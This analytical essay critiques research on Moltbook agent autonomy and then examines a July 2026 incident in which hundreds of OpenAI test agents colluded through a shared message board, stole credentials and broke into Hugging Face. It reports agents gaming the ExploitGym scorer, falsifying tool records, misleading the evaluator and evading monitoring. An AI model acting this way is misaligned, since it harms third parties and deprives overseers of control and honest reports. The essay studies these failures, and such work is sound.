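Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate accounts that ran by themselves from accounts that people steered. The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Moltbook's instructions at first set at least four hours between heartbeats, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while a person could prompt it at any time. The signal is the *coefficient of variation* of the time between an account's posts:

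CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

An account that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of zero. If it posts at three one-hour intervals and then waits 13 hours, the mean interval is still four hours, but the CoV is about 1.3. Li classifies accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts that Li required. Of these, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and 29.9 per cent fell in between.

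Li did not know how any of the accounts were operated, so the method had to be checked indirectly. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and the type of X (formerly Twitter) account that owned the agent, showed no significant association with timing. Li takes this as evidence that each measures a different kind of influence, but the result also means that neither sign supports the timing measure.

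The main check uses an outage after a security breach on 31 January, when Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and takes this as confirmation that people steered them. But Li also writes that heartbeat agents resumed first because they needed no manual reconnection, and treats that as support too. The outage doesn't test the method if either order of return would confirm it.

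The dates are also doubtful. Li describes a 44-hour outage but gives start and end times 68 hours apart. A restart one day earlier, on 2 February, would make it 44 hours, and Price and colleagues counted 7,899 posts that day. If that date is right, Li's six-hour window opened a day after agents began to return, so it does not show which agents came back first.

### What the signal would miss

The table applies Li's formula to five invented accounts.

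| Posting pattern | Did a person intervene? | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every four hours | No | 0 | Autonomous |
| At a random one in five of its four-hourly checks | No | 0.89 | In between |
| Every four hours for about a week in total, with a 44-hour outage in the middle | No | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Every four hours for two days, then every half hour for one day | No | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
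| Every four hours for about a week, plus one extra post written by a person | Yes | 0.11 | Autonomous |

The second account follows the instructions and decides at each heartbeat whether it has something to post. If it posts with probability p at each heartbeat, its long-run CoV is √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of heartbeats.

Two real events could have made regular accounts look irregular. Li removed intervals shorter than a second but does not mention removing the gap left by the outage. If that gap remained, a perfectly regular account that was active before and after the outage would look human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues established from archived copies of the instruction files that Moltbook changed the heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, within Li's fourteen days. An agent that followed both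 versions would appear erratic.

The last account shows the opposite error. The signal classifies whole accounts, so it does not detect a single post by a person among the regular ones. This could easily have happened on Moltbook, because the breach exposed the keys of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with a key could post under that agent's name.

Timing would also fail to reveal an owner who tells an agent once what to believe or promote and then leaves it to run on its heartbeat, or one who prompts it on a fixed schedule. In one group of posts about minting a cryptocurrency token, Li's method classed 64 per cent as autonomous, although somebody presumably set those agents up to mint tokens. Accounts that only comment have no score, nor do the 82 per cent of accounts with fewer than five posts.

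Zerhoudi and colleagues instead treat irregular timing as a sign of automation. Among the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, 99 had irregular intervals, often with bursts of several actions in a second, which is faster than any person types. They counted comments as well as posts, so their scores are not directly comparable with Li's. Still, a high CoV fits both a person who intervenes at odd moments and a script that works in batches. A researcher could measure how often the signal is wrong by running agents on the site, steering only some of them, and comparing their scores.

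### The origin of the viral posts

Li looked at six themes that had drawn attention, found the earliest post on each, and concluded that people were behind most of them. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency had irregular timing. The first to post against humanity fell in the middle category. Li could not classify the first accounts to mention a secret language or to use the phrase "my human", but that phrase echoes Moltbook's instructions, which suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with.

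No theme started with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weak evidence because such accounts were rare. Four accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would have about a 51 per cent chance of including no autonomous accounts, and about a 39 per cent chance of including at least three irregular ones.

Li also relies on the decline of each theme after the restart. Anti-human content fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts, which Li attributes to people having to reconnect their agents. But "my human" also fell almost fourfold, which Li attributes to an interruption in the platform's automated suggestions. Other things had also changed, including which agents were active, so the declines alone do not show what caused them.

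Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the site. This is better evidence than the timing data that people shaped the viral material, but it does not show who wrote the rest.

### Different verdicts from the same platform

Some researchers found that Moltbook resembles a human community. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and found that, as on human forums, a few agents and posts account for much of the activity and popularity, and attention to a post fades over time. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that they responded strongly to social rewards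 and adopted the norms of particular submolts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found little sustained exchange in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. In 91.4 per cent of threads with comments, the agent that posted never joined the discussion. In 85.6 per cent, no comment received a reply. Submolts rarely kept to one subject, but Feng and colleagues' findings suggest that agents in them could still have shared a style or set of manners.

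These results are largely compatible because they measure different things. Popularity can become very unequal without any conversation, for instance if a site promotes whatever already has votes. Similar statistics therefore do not show that agents respond to each other as people do.

Success at joint tasks would be closer to coordination in the full sense. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which Moltbook agents succeeded at 6.7 per cent of cooperative tasks. Ruan calls this rate modest but statistically detectable, but does not give the success rate for agents working alone, which is needed to tell whether cooperation helped.

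Price and colleagues built two networks from the same data. One links agents that posted in the same submolt, and the other links each commenter to the agent that wrote the post. The submolt network divides into fairly distinct communities, with 35 per cent of links running between them, compared with 70 per cent in the comment network. The submolt network makes agents look more clearly grouped, but it also links agents that may never have read each other's posts.

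**Choice of baseline.** *Reciprocity* is the share of links that run in both directions. In Li's comment network it was 1.09 per cent, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks, so Li concludes that agents broadcast instead of conversing. If the same number of links had formed at random between the same agents, the expected reciprocity would be

68,207 / (22,620 × 22,619) ≈ 0.013 per cent

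The agents therefore returned comments about one-twentieth as often as people return contact, but about 80 times as often as would happen by chance. Some of that excess probably comes from very active agents that comment on almost everyone. A null model that preserved each agent's activity, like the one Alisch and colleagues used for their simulated society, would show how much. The comparison with people is also imperfect. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure of 3.3 per cent with 22 per cent on Twitter, but the latter counts people who follow each other, which takes less effort than exchanging comments.

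The share of Moltbook posts that received a comment fell from 90.1 per cent in the week before the heartbeat change of 5 February to 32.0 per cent in the week after it, because the number of posts grew faster than the number of comments. A study that ended on 4 February would have described a much more responsive forum than one that also covered the following week.

### One operator with many accounts

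According to Li, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, nearly all with one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The two counts cover different sets of agents. A separate X account for each agent is also poor evidence of a separate person, because one person can open many X accounts and 71 per cent of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography.

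Li describes an apparent bot farm of four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, or 32 per cent of those collected up to 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of their comments with usable timestamps came on a single day. Li argues, probably correctly, that one person ran all four, but separate people running the same script on the same list of new posts could produce similar gaps. The comments were also more varied than a typical account's, and Li accepts that this could point to several operators.

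Moltbook's registration and login records could help settle this by showing whether the four accounts shared an email address, network address or device. A model provider's billing records could show whether one customer paid for all the text. Someone who used separate addresses and ran an open model at home would leave neither trace.

### Shared default instructions

Agents whose owners have never met can behave alike because they load the same files. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 63.4 per cent of all posts were in one submolt, m/general, partly because every posting example in the archived instructions used it. An observer could mistake this concentration for the agents' choice of a meeting place. Automated commands for minting cryptocurrency tokens also contributed, making up 64 per cent of the posts there.

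Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat file and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell 48 per cent, from 33,868 to 17,616. An observer who hadn't seen the file could have thought the agents had agreed to post less. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to the new instruction, but posting had surged after another rule change on 25 February, so part of the fall may have been the end of that surge.

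Moltbook's server logs could show which accounts had fetched the new file and when. If agents with the new version posted less than agents still using the old one on the same day, the file would be the likely cause. Prompts stored by the model providers would also show each agent's personality file and any direct order from its owner just before a post. They would be far better evidence than timing on Li's question about human steering.

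### The ranking of posts

Many agents may comment on one post within minutes, without any contact between them, because the site showed it to all of them. If two agents each pick one of 1,000 new posts at random to comment on, they will pick the same post 0.1 per cent of the time. If both pick at random from the ten posts at the top of the feed, they will pick the same one 10 per cent of the time.

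The feed seems to have had a large influence. Li found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between two agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and inferred that agents mostly responded to whatever was new in their feeds. Votes may have reinforced the effect. In Price and colleagues' data, the earliest quarter of posting accounts averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the latest quarter averaged 1.9. Early visibility may have attracted further votes, but the early accounts also had more time to collect them and may have been promoted by the platform.

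To separate ranking from coordination, an investigator would need Moltbook's record of which posts it showed each agent, in what order and when. If agents converged on a post that the site had not shown them, they must have found it another way, perhaps through a private message. Voters' identities would also reveal any groups of accounts that consistently voted for each other. If Moltbook randomised the order of posts separately for each agent, a shared ranking could not explain why agents still chose the same posts, though a shared model or shared instructions could.

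## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion seen from outside and from inside

Researchers who study Moltbook have never had the login records and stored prompts that would show who was behind its accounts. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators did get internal records, so the earlier accounts of the event can be checked against later ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published its first account before it knew whose agents they were, and a second after OpenAI had come forward. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

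Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, observed the agents through its logs. Unlike an API customer, it had sent them no prompts and received no replies. It still faced a similar problem, because its unusually detailed logs showed what the agents did to its systems but not the weights, activations or reasoning behind those actions, and it could not see most of the messages between the agents.

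### The first account

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. It attributed the attack to an "autonomous agent framework" that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company's log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events.

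Hugging Face was right that the attack was automated and ran in many places at once. It did not say how many agents were involved, and it could not have worked that out by counting sandboxes, because an agent can use many sandboxes or share one with many other agents.

Hugging Face also did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. In fact, the agents ran on OpenAI's models in an internal test for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and no person had ordered an attack. Both of Hugging Face's explanations were wrong, although more logs of the same kind might have helped it choose between them.

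Hugging Face also wrote that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity". Calling activity a decoy implies that it was meant to mislead, which is hard to establish from logs. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the company's later timeline, most of the attacker's actions failed. Some of the decoys may have been failed actions, since METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by people.

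### How the two companies matched their records

Neither company identified the source of the attack from its own records alone. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own agents, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

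According to OpenAI, two of the credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced during its response. A shared credential is better evidence than similar behaviour, because two unconnected parties are very unlikely to produce the same secret by chance. But both could find the same credential exposed on the internet, where the agents had found a number of Hugging Face users' credentials. Coincidence became much less likely because the name of an OpenAI server and a storage account that the agents had used also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

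Hugging Face's records therefore contained a server name that pointed directly to OpenAI. OpenAI's report does not establish when Hugging Face first noticed the name or understood what it meant.

### "The agent" in the late-July timeline

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates Hugging Face's detailed timeline to 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

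By then Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's models were involved, but it still described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The singular may have referred loosely to the whole system. If it meant one agent, it was wrong, because there were several hundred.

Measuring the volume of activity could not have corrected the mistake. The recorded period lasted almost 108 hours, so 17,600 actions amount to one every 22 seconds on average. A single fast program could keep up that pace, and so could 700 agents acting about 25 times each.

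The source of the logs also made it harder to count the agents. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attacker had used. According to METR, OpenAI's agents took over a sandbox belonging to another company's customer on the morning of 9 July and later used it as a base for the attack. If this was the same sandbox, as the dates suggest, commands from many agents reached Hugging Face through a single sandbox. The agents also shared stolen credentials, so several of them could have looked like one user.

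The sandbox may also explain why sources disagree about when the attack began. Fortune gives 9 July, the date of the first recovered action. METR and OpenAI date the first access to Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. METR found that the agents first used the sandbox for online research, so some of the 17,600 actions may have had little to do with Hugging Face.

Dubach also notes that if investigators find no sign of bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, something may still have left the system.

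### Counting the agents from inside

METR's team had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board that the agents had made from OpenAI's shared software cache. It contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which the team reduced to more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

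METR concluded from these that about 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had intended all the agents to work in isolation. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figure of 700 depends on what counts as taking part. An AI classifier counted both agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems and agents that did clearly related work, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. An agent that only searched might never have appeared in Hugging Face's logs, so even a perfect outside count could have been lower than METR's.

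The investigators also needed nearly complete data before they could trust the names on the board. At first they weren't sure that each name belonged to one agent, and they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project. Once they could trace almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, they realised "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators.

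The table compares the four accounts on the number of agents, the channel, the motive and the model.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | METR, 26 August | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Right that many sandboxes were involved; could not count agents | Wrong if "the agent" was meant as a count | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | Described an "agent collective" |
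| Channel | Right about control traffic on public services; could not see the message board | Same view from its own logs | Recovered most of the board; missed some messages sent elsewhere | Responders found an earlier board on 27 June, but its significance did not reach the leaders responsible |
| Motive | Offered none | Partly right: to steal test solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find or steal solutions |
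| Model | Did not know; both suggestions were wrong | Right, after OpenAI had come forward | Internal research model about 95%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% | The same two models, mainly the internal one |

### Two readings of the motive

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In the passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents expected to find the test's solutions on its servers and broke in to steal them. METR judged that most of the agents were more interested in how the automated scorer worked.

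An agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would each want private test data and records of earlier attempts. The two explanations therefore looked nearly the same in Hugging Face's logs.

METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents, all of which joined during the busiest hour, and label every motive they expressed. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 had both labels. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. METR's team had no time to check these labels closely, and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

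The agents' view of their situation is better evidence for METR's reading. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks by an unintended route, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer not found in the intended way. Stealing the answers would not have solved that problem, but information about the scorer might have.

The belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hugging Face had little chance of inferring a motive that depended on a mistake recorded only in the agents' reasoning and messages.

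People who could read the transcripts did not fully agree either. OpenAI reviewed the incident from the inside and, like Hugging Face, described an attempt to find or steal solutions. The accounts differ partly in emphasis, since OpenAI also found that models tried to persuade the evaluator that they had not cheated. METR found that many agents had no clear plan and joined in the vague hope of finding something useful to share, although written reasoning can leave out considerations that influenced an agent.

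### Contact and common causes

The message board shows that the agents communicated. METR could often trace a message from the agent that wrote it to one that read it and then changed what it was doing. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

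Some exchanges show one agent deferring to another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could help only the rest of the group. The agents' coordination was also collusion, because they were supposed to work alone, were trying to defeat the test's rules, and harmed a third party.

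But the agents also had a great deal in common before they exchanged any messages. Most ran on the same model, and many had the same kind of problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

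Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways around them, and the shared software cache was one of the few tools they could use. Training had also made this kind of behaviour more likely. In OpenAI's retrospective review, sharing of unintended data between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. Agents could also think of searching Hugging Face without the July board. On 13 May, an agent in an unrelated training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file.

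METR found an example of two agents apparently inventing the same thing independently. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own. In its reasoning, the second agent described the idea as a new solution to the clutter on the board, and METR believes it had not copied the first. The first clear case of copying that METR's search found came later, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and decided to follow the convention. An observer who saw only the mailboxes would probably have assumed that each agent copied the one before.

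The agents could also misjudge how messaging had spread among them. The agent that started the main board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, but according to METR's account, they had found that agent's messages and begun to post their own.

The timing is the best evidence that messages spread the attack. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the result and posted it on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Shared weights and impossible tasks cannot by themselves explain the sudden rise, because both had been present the day before.

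METR's figures still have no comparison group, because its main analysis covers only agents that used the board at some point, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The analysis cannot show how often agents that never found the board tried to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could use its own records to compare agents that found the board with agents that didn't, among those with the same unsolved tasks and similar budgets. The comparison would be imperfect, since more persistent agents may have been more likely to find the board.

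The end of the attack is also hard to interpret. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Activity then fell, but the effect of losing the coordinators can't be separated from the effect of losing so many ordinary participants, so the drop doesn't show whether the group depended on its coordinators.

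### Gaps in the inside record

The first transcripts METR received gave a very incomplete picture. OpenAI had assembled about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test their completeness, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of them to its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

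For the team's third visit, OpenAI used a simpler selection rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another 6 to a likely author. It estimates that its data cover slightly over 90 per cent of activity on the board. Agents also exchanged some messages through other services, but METR believes these carried only a small minority of the traffic.

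Most transcripts recorded when an agent started and stopped but not when it took each action. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test this method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two messages and so change which agent seemed to influence the other.

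METR reports that agents had falsified small tool records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts at this it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

METR's team could not have read the transcripts unaided, because many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than seven years to finish. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free.

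Sol's analysis of the transcripts was questionable, because agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of their Sol agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They did not notice Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it.

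Hugging Face had also used AI for its analysis. The hosted models it tried first refused to process logs full of attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. GLM-5.2 had no connection to the attack, but no access to the attackers' reasoning either. If OpenAI allowed another developer's model to access the data, that model could reread a random sample of METR's transcripts, and people could check the cases where it and Sol disagreed.

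METR could not run the main model, so it could not replay that model's runs with a message changed. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR did have access to Sol, but Sol powered only about one attacker in twenty. METR's conclusions about cause therefore rest on the order of events and on what the agents wrote.

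### The terms of access

OpenAI decided much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the seven agreed questions that the investigation answered. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used since May, how the behaviour arose in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or whether the agents had attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private report contained more than 100.

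An obvious criticism of these terms is that a company under investigation should not choose the dates, supply the evidence and edit the findings. The restriction on training matters most for questions about coordination, because training is a common cause of all the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's report covers the events of May and the trends in training, but OpenAI is the only source for both.

METR defends the arrangement partly by pointing to what OpenAI provided. OpenAI invited the team back twice, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions from the investigators and made Sol available without the filters that had blocked their work. METR took no payment apart from the API credits. METR opens its report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is a safeguard because METR could have declined to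 make it.

METR also argues that harsh treatment could discourage companies from inviting investigators in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this concern affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but says it stands by its substantive claims. The opening statement covers what OpenAI removed, but readers cannot tell what METR itself chose to soften or leave out.

METR's argument is strongest when compared with what the public would have had without the visits, which was Hugging Face's inference from its logs and OpenAI's description of its own agents. Both accounts treated theft of the solutions as central. A regulator with legal powers to demand records could avoid depending on OpenAI's goodwill, but it would still face gaps in the data and far more text than its staff could read.

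### The warning of 27 June

OpenAI staff had seen the agents communicating well before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team observed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software cache as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

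Heavy traffic from the agents brought the cache down on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, took the compromised system offline and blocked the routes agents had used to gain control of it. It reports that the board's existence and the significance of the communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

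OpenAI had access to the agents' messages and reasoning throughout, but it connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion only after a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems eight days earlier.
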